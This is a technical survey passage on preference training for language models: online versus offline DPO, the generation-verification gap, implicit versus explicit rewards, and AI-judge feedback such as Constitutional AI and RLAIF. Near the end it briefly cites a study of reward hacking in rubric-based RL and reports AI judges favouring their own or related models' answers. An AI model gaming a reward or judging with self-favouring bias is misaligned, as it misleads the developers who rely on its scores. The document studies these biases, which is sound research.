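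*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to answer questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When it learned by imitating a larger model, its accuracy on other tasks fell by an average of 38.5 points. When it was trained with GRPO, that accuracy did not fall, and its MMLU score improved more. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which covers ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after imitation but was 41.2% after GRPO.

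Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were learning to follow formatting instructions. So most of the protection came from training on fresh samples, not from the penalty. HyPO differs because it learns preferences from stored text, which pulls the policy away from the reference model, and uses fresh samples only to compute the penalty that counters this pull.

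Chen and colleagues had the starting model write five answers to each prompt and trained it on the correct ones. Sampling only once still led to severe forgetting, but repeating the sampling at the start of every epoch largely prevented it in Qwen models, with about the same accuracy on the new task as imitating the larger model. Samples can therefore help even when they are an epoch old.

They found a looser link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. A small Llama model moved further from its starting point when trained to imitate the larger model's MMLU answers than when trained to imitate its own, but it forgot less. Fresh samples also have limits. In a simulation that used bell curves in place of language, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new task was far from anything the model already did.

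All the fresh-sample runs in these comparisons used correctness labels, so they cannot show whether the protection depends on those labels. Shenfeld and colleagues proved a result that suggests part of the answer. Sampling from a policy and keeping only the accepted responses gives a distribution that is closer to the policy, in reverse KL, than any other distribution over accepted responses. Suppose a model writes two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Filtering its samples raises those probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, at a reverse KL of 0.92 from the original model. Imitating an annotator who always writes the second answer gives a reverse KL of 2.30.

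The proof doesn't require the accepted answers to be correct. The KL of a filtering step is $\log(1/a)$, where $a$ is the share of samples the label accepts, so mistaken labels that accept 40% of the samples would move the model as far as accurate labels that accept 40%. Labels that accept only 1% would move it by a KL of 4.6, even if the samples are fresh. In theory, then, the protection depends on how often the labels accept what the model already writes, and their accuracy affects only whether the model learns the right thing. Neither study tested this by corrupting or removing the labels. The closest evidence from unlabeled samples is HyPO's unchanged MT-Bench score, which is hard to interpret because of the added length penalty.

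## How fresh samples can help without adding information

Tang and colleagues found that an online policy beat an offline one even though both relied on the same old labels. A short argument suggests that this should be impossible:

1. Online training produces its fresh pairs and imputed labels from the old labels, the starting model and random numbers.
2. Computation cannot create information about what people prefer.
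3. The fresh pairs therefore contain no information about human preferences beyond what the old labels and the starting model contain.
4. Offline training also has the old labels and the starting model.
5. Online training should therefore do no better than offline training.

The claim about computation is the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let $H$ stand for what people prefer, $D$ for the old labels and $S$ for the fresh pairs with their imputed labels. For a given starting model, $S$ depends on $H$ only through $D$, and it follows that

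$$I(H; S) \le I(H; D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(H; D, S) = I(H; D),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal reasoner who already had the old labels would learn nothing more about people's preferences from the fresh pairs.

The argument doesn't apply if the reward model starts from a different pretrained model or trains on extra comparisons, as is common in practice, because it then has information that the offline policy lacks. But online training can also outperform offline training when both start from the same model and use the same labels.

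Even in that case, the conclusion follows only if offline training already gets everything useful out of the old labels. The data-processing inequality doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns a learner with unlimited computing power. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so telling someone the primes adds no information in this sense, but it helps anyone who can't factor the product. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information for learners with limited computation, and under this measure computation can create information. The measure concerns data in general, so it shows why the argument is incomplete but doesn't explain why online preference training succeeds.

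A learner can also perform poorly because it chooses the wrong explanation for its data. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie near a straight line. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten, yet a line usually predicts the next measurement better. Switching from the polynomial to the line requires no new data. Similarly, many policies can fit the same preference labels, and some write much better responses than others.

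Online training could therefore help by making a good policy easier to compute, or by selecting a different policy from those that fit the labels.

### When both methods should give the same policy

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) worked out conditions under which the argument's conclusion does hold. They compared two ways of scoring a response. One is an *explicit reward model*, the separate scoring model used in standard RLHF. The other is the *implicit reward* defined by the policy itself, which is $\beta h_\pi(x,y)$ in DPO and $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ without a reference policy.

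Their simplest theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses. It assumes that the explicit reward models can express exactly the same scoring functions as the policies' implicit rewards, and that every stage of training finds the exact optimum. Under these conditions, RLHF and direct training on the labels produce the same policy.

The proof is short. Both methods minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss, on the same labels, over the same set of functions. If direct training finds the policy $\hat\pi$, the fitted reward model must be $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. The best policy for a reward $\hat r$ is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, so

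$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat\pi(y' \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x),$$

and reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training had already found.

With a reference policy, the theorem also assumes that training can reach the policies that fit the labels best out of all possible policies. To illustrate the result with the earlier three-response example, suppose DPO with $\beta = 1$ changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Its implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. If a developer uses these rewards as a reward model and runs RLHF from the same reference policy, the best policy again has probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

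The theorems hold for any set of labels, however small or narrow. If online training does better in an experiment that matches this setup, at least one of the theorems' assumptions must fail.

### A comparison that contradicts the theorem

Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so the assumption of equal expressive power is not far-fetched. Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction with Pythia models on the TL;DR summarization task:

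1. They trained a model on human-written summaries to get the reference policy.
2. In the offline arm, they trained this policy with DPO on about 93,000 stored human preferences.
3. For the online arm, they added an output layer to a copy of the same model, fitted it to the same preferences and froze it as the reward model.
4. The policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt in the preference data, and the reward model ranked them.
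5. They trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst of each 25, using the same settings and number of steps as in the offline arm.

GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives win rates from a revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, with three random seeds per method.

| Training after the reference policy | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
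|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. In an experiment in the paper's first version, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the fraction of preference data used to train both methods varied. Extra training doesn't explain the advantage, because for the smaller model, an offline pass followed by an online pass ended 7 points higher than two offline passes with the same number of steps.

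GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to explain it either. Swamy and colleagues also evaluated the policies without GPT-4o, using a measure that combines fit to the preference data with reverse KL from the reference policy. A round of online DPO after offline DPO improved this measure too, so offline DPO had not found the best policy by that standard. But DPO doesn't optimize this measure directly, and weak control of the KL could account for some of the difference.

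To save computation, the policy in the "online" arm generated all its summaries once, before the round of training began, so they were fresh at the first update and out of date by the last. Besides the source of the summaries, the two arms differed in how pairs were labeled and selected. The reward model labeled the online pairs, and each pair consisted of the two extremes of 25 attempts, while the offline pairs had no such selection. The experiment is good evidence against the equivalence in practice, but on its own it can't show which of these differences mattered.

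### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues rejected

Tang and colleagues had concluded that there is something valuable about the policy's own samples. Swamy and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain how the samples help, because the new labels come from a model fitted to the old ones. They add that sampling isn't strictly necessary. Given the reward model, a developer could in theory compute the best policy by working backward from complete responses to the first token, but there are far too many possible summaries to do this in practice. So the samples add no new information about preferences, but they may still make the computation feasible.

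They accept that part of the gap arises because offline methods fail to keep the policy near the reference policy (the coverage account), but they doubt that this explains all of it. They point out that HyPO still falls short of fully online training, that SimPO gets good results, and that online methods also win on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy matters little. They also note that both arms of their own experiment used the same regularizer. This last point is weak because only the online arm applied the regularizer to text the policy had written, so the coverage account predicts a gap here as well.

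Offline training might also be harder to optimize. Swamy and colleagues see no reason why it should be, given the same loss and number of steps, but they tested a subtler version of the idea. Redundant data can make a solution easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. If fresh samples help in this way, more of them should help more. Adding prompts from the human-written summaries nearly tripled the online training data, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Swamy and colleagues count this against the hypothesis, but the gains would also be small if the original prompts had already provided most of the computational benefit.

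Swamy and colleagues rejected another explanation for the gap between online and offline training, that explicit reward models are better at using varied data. The TL;DR preferences compare summaries from many sources, so the team built a narrower dataset in which the reference policy wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the better one. If variety had caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk. With the smaller model, offline DPO reached 56.8%, and a subsequent online round still raised this to 65.2%.

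However, online DPO from the reference policy reached only 58.8% on this dataset, and its lead over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues were not surprised, because the reference policy now wrote the summaries in both arms and the main difference was who labeled them. The result suggests that much of the original gap came from who wrote the summaries. It is not conclusive, because GPT-4o also judged the final policies, so training directly on its choices may have helped the offline arm.

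The remaining possible explanation was that explicit reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues trained explicit models, implicit rewards without a reference policy, and ordinary DPO policies on the same preferences. On held-out human comparisons, the explicit models were the most accurate and DPO's implicit rewards the least. When each scorer chose the best of $n$ new summaries, the same ranking emerged as $n$ grew. So explicit models generalized better, but they were already more accurate on familiar kinds of data. Swamy and colleagues therefore looked for a cause of both differences.

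### Learning to judge and learning to write

Their preferred explanation is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that judging a response is easier to learn than producing a good one. In their maze example, a learner can judge routes just by recognizing which ones reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to find its own way from anywhere in the maze, it has to know the best direction at every point.

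A language model faces a similar problem because it writes one token at a time. Suppose people give a summary 2 points if it mentions how the story ended and 0 otherwise. The reference policy begins half its summaries with "After" and half with "My". It mentions the ending in 80% of the summaries that begin with "After" and 20% of those that begin with "My". A reward model has to learn only to check for the ending. The best policy also has to choose a first word, and this requires the value of a partial response $y_{\le t}$,

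$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over the ways the reference policy might finish it. With $\beta = 1$, "After" has a value of 1.81 and "My" has a value of 0.82. The best policy begins with "After" 73% of the time, although people don't care about the first word at all. These values depend on the reference policy's habits as well as on what people like.

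Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO adjusts next-token probabilities directly, so it has to learn the values of partial responses from the preference labels. RLHF can learn the reward from the labels and then work out those values by sampling.

This doesn't yet explain why learning the reward should take fewer labels. If the reward models and policies can express the same functions, there are equally many of each to search, and neither has an advantage under standard learning theory. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both. Fitting an explicit reward model then tends to find a simple reward that explains the labels, and reinforcement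 learning finds a policy that is best for it. Together, these two steps search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct training also searches other policies that fit the labels.

They prove that, if the reinforcement learning stage is exact, RLHF selects the policy in this restricted set that best fits the labels. Restricting the search in this way corresponds to choosing the line over the polynomial in the earlier comparison. The improvement therefore comes from fitting the reward model to the old labels, and fresh samples are the practical way to transfer it to the policy.

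Swamy and colleagues also tested directly whether summaries are easier to judge than to write. Policies with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters wrote up to 25 summaries per post, and reward models of several sizes chose among them. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. A larger policy improved the results. This fits the idea that judging needs less capacity than writing, but picking the best of 25 is mild optimization. Larger scorers did help under the stronger optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton and, later, Raychev and colleagues studied.

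### Two tasks where the gap should disappear

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an output is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

They first shortened the response. When a response is a single token, there are no partial responses to evaluate, and a simple formula converts the reward into the best policy. They approximated this case with two-word summaries, using training pairs that GPT-4o wrote and ranked. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it to 23.2%. In the ordinary task, that further round had added almost 10 points.

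They then made the judge's task harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. The model never sees the human summary. A perfect judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. They ranked the reference policy's summaries by ROUGE-L and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further online round gave 0.352, and a second offline pass gave 0.358.

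Both results match the prediction, but each task changes several things at once. The two-word task has shorter responses, a different writer and a different labeler. Very short responses also give the policy less room to drift toward text that the stored pairs don't cover, so the coverage account predicts a small gap too. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model has to rank summaries by their overlap with a text that isn't in its input. If it ranks new summaries poorly, almost any explanation would predict that online training fails.

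The experiment with different amounts of data was not a severe test either, because Swamy and colleagues' account is compatible with both a constant gap and a shrinking one. In theory the gap should vanish with unlimited labels, which would determine the best policy directly. Swamy and colleagues found a constant gap and argue that it fits their account because the fitted reward models may become more complicated as the number of labels increases.

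Swamy and colleagues also arrived at their explanation by rejecting alternatives, most of which they rejected only as complete explanations. Weak regularization, easier computation and a better match between the training text and the policy's own writing could each account for a few points, and they acknowledge that they can't conclusively rule these factors out.

### Why implicit rewards can judge worse

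Other researchers have confirmed that explicit and implicit rewards generalize differently. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds when trained on the same preferences, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, practically a tie. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

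They then used each scorer to label fresh samples. After offline DPO, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. After two more rounds of DPO on new responses, the win rate rose to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. Both runs used the same sampling procedure and original preferences, so the explicit model's better interpretation of the old labels made the fresh samples more useful.

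In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that an implicit reward can learn to judge responses without learning to write them. This removes one reason for attributing the difference to the generation-verification gap. An implicit reward depends on how much the probability of a response has changed, not on how large it is. A policy can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta$ is 5, that factor is about 148. A policy that began by writing a correct answer once in a billion attempts could then rank every pair correctly and still write a correct answer only about once in 7 million attempts.

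They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but mathematicians widely believe they are hard to find in general. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. When asked to write routes, the Pythia model never produced a correct one.

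Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in generalization to how much each kind of reward model depends on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of the response's particular tokens. Training that makes "yes" more likely may leave "certainly" unchanged or even make it less likely, since raising one token's probability at a position leaves less for the others.

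In a controlled test, the researchers trained models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data.

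| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
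| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did much better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They had no such advantage when the subject changed, and after training on chat they were 10 points worse at judging mathematics and code. Their advantage applies during preference training when a policy answers familiar kinds of prompts in new words, which happens often.

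These results remove one piece of support for the account of Swamy and colleagues, who had used the generation-verification gap to explain why explicit reward models rank held-out pairs more accurately. They don't refute the account. Razin and colleagues allow that the gap may still explain why policies trained with RLHF write better than policies trained with DPO, though they suggest that reliance on wording is another possible cause. In both explanations, the reward model generalizes better from the old labels than direct training does, and training on fresh samples transfers that advantage to the policy.

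The Hamiltonian policy is also an extreme case of Tang and colleagues' observation that a model can be good at ranking responses without being good at writing them. Fresh samples would help this policy little, because it never writes a correct route for even a perfect judge to reward.

### When the models are too limited

The equivalence theorem with a reference policy assumes that training can reach the best-fitting policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) examined what happens, even with unlimited labels and perfect optimization, when the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the right answer.

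| Which models can represent the right answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Both | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Only the reward model | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Only the policy | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Neither, and both have the same limits | RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, but online DPO can beat both |

In Shi and colleagues' analysis, online DPO receives true preferences for its fresh pairs, so its advantage in the last case depends on new labels as well as new samples. When only the policy is too limited, online DPO can still fall short of RLHF, even with these new labels. They cite the ROUGE-L result in support. They attribute it to a policy that was too limited, whereas Swamy and colleagues attribute it to the disappearance of the generation-verification gap. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

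Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which learning a reward takes fewer labels than learning a policy. The response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce its squared error to about $k \log d / n$, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least about $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, compared with 1,000 for $d$. As in the example with "After" and "My", the value of a first token mixes the reward with the reference policy's probabilities, so features that don't affect the reward still affect the policy.

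This makes the idea of a simple reward and a complicated policy precise, but the proof relies on a special way of fitting the reward model that lets only a few features count. For a more practical method, the guaranteed error is about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies when $n$ is at least around $d^2$, and in that range the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's limit. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for reward models as developers usually train them. But in a small experiment with a GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards when labels were scarce.

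### Larger models and longer tasks

Swamy and colleagues used policies of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the gap between online and offline training may be smaller in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026) compares online and offline methods for training models to evaluate code. GRPO's lead over DPO in picking the best program from a list fell from 23.3 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points with 14 billion. GRPO and DPO have different losses, so only part of this lead may come from fresh samples. Tang and colleagues, who kept the loss fixed, also saw the gap narrow as the policy grew, though slowly.

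Swamy and colleagues expect a wider gap on tasks that require longer planning, such as conversations with many turns or work by AI agents, because checking an outcome is then much easier than reaching it. The wording explanation gives no obvious reason to expect this, but the coverage account does, because longer responses give a policy more ways to drift from the stored data. An experiment to distinguish the coverage account from theirs would have to vary the need for planning while keeping response length fixed.

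## Relabeling fresh samples with AI judges

Unlike a frozen reward model, an AI judge often doesn't need to be fitted to the old labels. Both models' parameters stay fixed while the policy trains, but the judge's labels depend on its own training and on the instructions in its prompt.

This changes the data-processing argument from the previous section. Let $T$ stand for the judge's training data and $P$ for the instructions. The limit on what the fresh pairs and their labels can reveal about human preferences is then

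$$I(H; S) \le I(H; D, T, P)$$

instead of $I(H; D)$. $T$ contains a great deal of human writing, and often other people's preference labels, so the new limit can be much higher. In the earlier three-response example, the reward model gave a confident falsehood a score of 2 because annotators had seen few answers like it. A judge that knows the relevant fact could give it a low score without any new human label.

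The judge's label is still a prediction of what people prefer, not new evidence of it, because no person has read the new response.

### Online AI feedback

In online AI feedback, the method of Guo and colleagues, each training step has four parts:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The developer inserts the prompt and both responses into a set of instructions for the judge. For summaries, the instructions define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and ask the judge to output "1" or "2".
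3. The judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" give a preference. The developer repeats the question with the responses in the opposite order and averages the results.
4. The preferred response becomes the chosen one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair.

The policy was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was the large version. The offline arm used DPO on stored response pairs that humans had labeled. Human raters then compared the two policies and scored their responses from 1 to 5.

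| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

Offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 steps on the summarization task, while online DPO kept improving. But the raters saw the best version of each policy, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Online training also beat offline training in 65% of summary comparisons when both used the IPO loss, and in 71% when both used SLiC.

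Raters also compared summaries from four methods at once: online DPO, offline DPO, RLHF, and RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which fits a reward model to AI labels before training the policy. They preferred online DPO 58% of the time. Its summaries were longer, which can sway raters, but at similar lengths its summaries still scored higher than those from the other methods.

A developer can change the goal of this training by rewriting the judge's instructions. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge to prefer "helpful and short" responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and with "helpful and very short" it fell to 40. Human ratings of helpfulness also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, but stayed above the starting policy's 3.19. With a reward model, the same change would have required collecting new labels and retraining the model.

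The judge can also be weaker than the policy. Labels from the extra-small PaLM 2 improved a policy based on the next size up, though less than labels from the large model did. Guo and colleagues point out that choosing between responses is easier than writing them.

### Fitting a reward model or scoring directly

Alignment training used AI labels earlier, to fit the reward model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary language, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

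In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, criticized its answers according to a randomly drawn principle, and revised them. The researchers trained a model to imitate the revisions. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and to human labels for helpfulness, then used it to train the policy.

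Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harm. Part of the difference reflects a change of goal: the earlier annotators had rewarded evasive answers, but Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain its objections. They told the evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The existing human labels could not reflect this new goal, but Bai and colleagues could get AI labels that did just by writing new instructions.

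In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly by training a reward model on each kind and a policy against each reward model. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with AI labels (RLAIF) to the starting policy's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained with human labels (RLHF). When raters compared the two trained policies with each other, they were evenly split, and the result was similar for helpful dialogue. On harmlessness, they judged 88% of RLAIF responses harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF responses. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

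Both studies used the judge only before reinforcement learning began, and a frozen reward model then scored the fresh samples. To avoid relying on outdated scores, Lee and colleagues also tried direct scoring, in which the judge rates each fresh response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the response scores 7.4, which the researchers then rescale to between −1 and 1.

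With an extra-small judge in both arms, raters preferred summaries from direct scoring to those from training with a reward model 60% of the time. Guo and colleagues found a larger difference with a large judge. They ran online DPO with the reward model from their RLAIF arm, which had learned from that judge's labels, and the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against one trained with the judge itself. Both policies trained on fresh samples, so the difference came from using the reward model instead of the judge to supply preferences. The reward model could have lost information when it learned from the judge's labels, or it could have generalized badly to later responses, and neither experiment separates these causes.

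The form of the label may also matter. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges agreed with people more often when they scored responses than when they chose between two. Its method, which trains the model to imitate fresh responses in proportion to their scores, also outperformed online AI feedback when GPT-4-Turbo judged the results.

### Rubrics

Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as a newer use of AI judges, for subjects where no program can check the answer. A constitution applies the same principles to many prompts, while a rubric lists criteria for one prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study by the data company Scale AI, have the judge decide whether each criterion $k$ holds ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). The reward is

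$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where positive weights $w_k$ mark desirable properties and negative weights mark undesirable ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 5 to naming a drug interaction, 3 to advising a visit to a doctor, and −2 to recommending a dose without asking the patient's age. A response that names the interaction, omits the advice and recommends no dose scores $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$.

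Such detailed labels can help even when the samples stay on-policy throughout. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested this with questions about images. It drew 32 responses per prompt and compared filtering them by final outcome with filtering them by rubric scores, using the same starting model and training recipe. On-policy responses alone were not enough, and the gains depended on the rubric.

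Cost affects which judge a developer can use. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy and the regular judge on the task of planning alignment research. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 acts as an expert, reviewing some of the samples and writing feedback for the regular judge. The researchers use training on Opus's scores throughout as the benchmark for the best possible performance, but consider it impractical for ordinary training. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's account of its open models, describes a simpler way to choose a judge. Its developers had several GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then compared the resulting policies.

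### Fresh sampling or distillation?

When the judge is more capable than the policy, its labels can pass on some of that capability. This is a form of distillation (training one model on another's output), and it doesn't require fresh samples. A policy trained with online AI feedback could therefore improve mainly because the judge is more capable.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested how much the gains from AI feedback depend on which model's answers are imitated first. They trained models to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts. For the remaining prompts, GPT-4 chose between a GPT-3.5 answer and one from the model under training, which was then trained on these choices with DPO. This raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 for most base models. But imitating GPT-4's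 answers worked as well or better for every base model, and when a model had already learned from those answers, training on GPT-4's labels added little.

They conclude that the apparent benefit of AI feedback came mostly from judging with a stronger model than the one that wrote the initial training answers. However, only one answer in each pair came from the model being trained, so the experiment did not test fully fresh sampling. GPT-4 also judged the final models and may have favored those that had learned to write like it.

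*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of favoritism. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model to imitate each set of answers. The three models then judged the students. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and another judge's rate for the same student. If a judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

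Averaged over two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 24% with a Mistral student and 28% with a Qwen student. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect depends on which models are used. The effect was largest for the smallest students and grew with the share of training data that came from the related model. This problem could also affect Sharma and colleagues' comparison, but its size there is unknown because GPT-4 influenced both arms.

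The missing control, as noted earlier, is a run in which the same judge relabels the stored responses:

| Run | Responses | Labels | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Stored | Old human labels | |
| Relabeled DPO | Stored | AI judge | Effect of the judge's labels |
| Online AI feedback | Fresh | Same AI judge | Effect of fresh samples |

The last two runs should use the same judge instructions, loss and number of pairs, and people or an unrelated model should evaluate the results. A further run that trains the model to imitate the judge's own answers would show whether labeling is the best use of the judge.

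The main experiment of Guo and colleagues compares the first row with the third. Their results with smaller judges give some indication of how much each change contributed. With the extra-small judge, summaries from online DPO scored 3.41, slightly below offline DPO's 3.46 and far below the 3.95 achieved with the large judge. Fresh samples were therefore not enough to beat human labels on stored pairs without a better judge. But in Lee and colleagues' tests, the extra-small judge agreed with human choices between summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one. Fresh sampling may have made up for much of that deficit, but measuring how much would require results for the missing middle row.

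For the experiments in the last two rows, Sun and colleagues used the ranking model PairRM to label responses. In the first round, fresh samples worked better for Llama-3, while stored ones worked better for Zephyr. After a second round of the same kind, Llama-3's length-corrected win rate was 44.5% with its own samples and 27.8% with stored pairs. Its responses had become 29% longer with its own samples and 10% shorter with stored pairs, although PairRM had labeled both.

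Other studies found that the result depends on which model wrote the stored responses. *InCo-DPO* (2025) scored a model's own samples and those of the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The stronger model's responses were better training data for a Mistral base model, but worse for two models that already followed instructions well. *CroCo* (2026), which trains multilingual models, replaced EuroLLM-9B's own responses with those of the smaller aya-3B and saw gains of at most 1.7 points, much less than with EuroLLM's own responses. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), DPO on fresh pairs and DPO on stored pairs differed by less than a point, and an even mixture of the two did best. So with the same labeler, fresh samples often help but don't always beat good stored ones.

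### Errors in the judge's labels

An AI judge's choice can depend on the order of the two responses. Lee and colleagues found this position bias mainly in smaller judges. Averaging over both orders cancels a constant preference for the first or second position, but requires a second query. A bias toward longer answers is harder to correct, because longer answers are sometimes better. A developer can tell the judge to prefer short answers, as Guo and colleagues did, but this may penalize useful detail.

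Judges also tend to favor their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models answered medical questions and ranked one another's answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 0.3 to 2.9 ranks on average. The models that gave the best answers were not necessarily the most biased. One judge gave its own answers fewer points than other judges gave them, so a measure based on raw points would have missed its bias. But it was even stricter with competing answers, and ranked its own above 93.7% of them.

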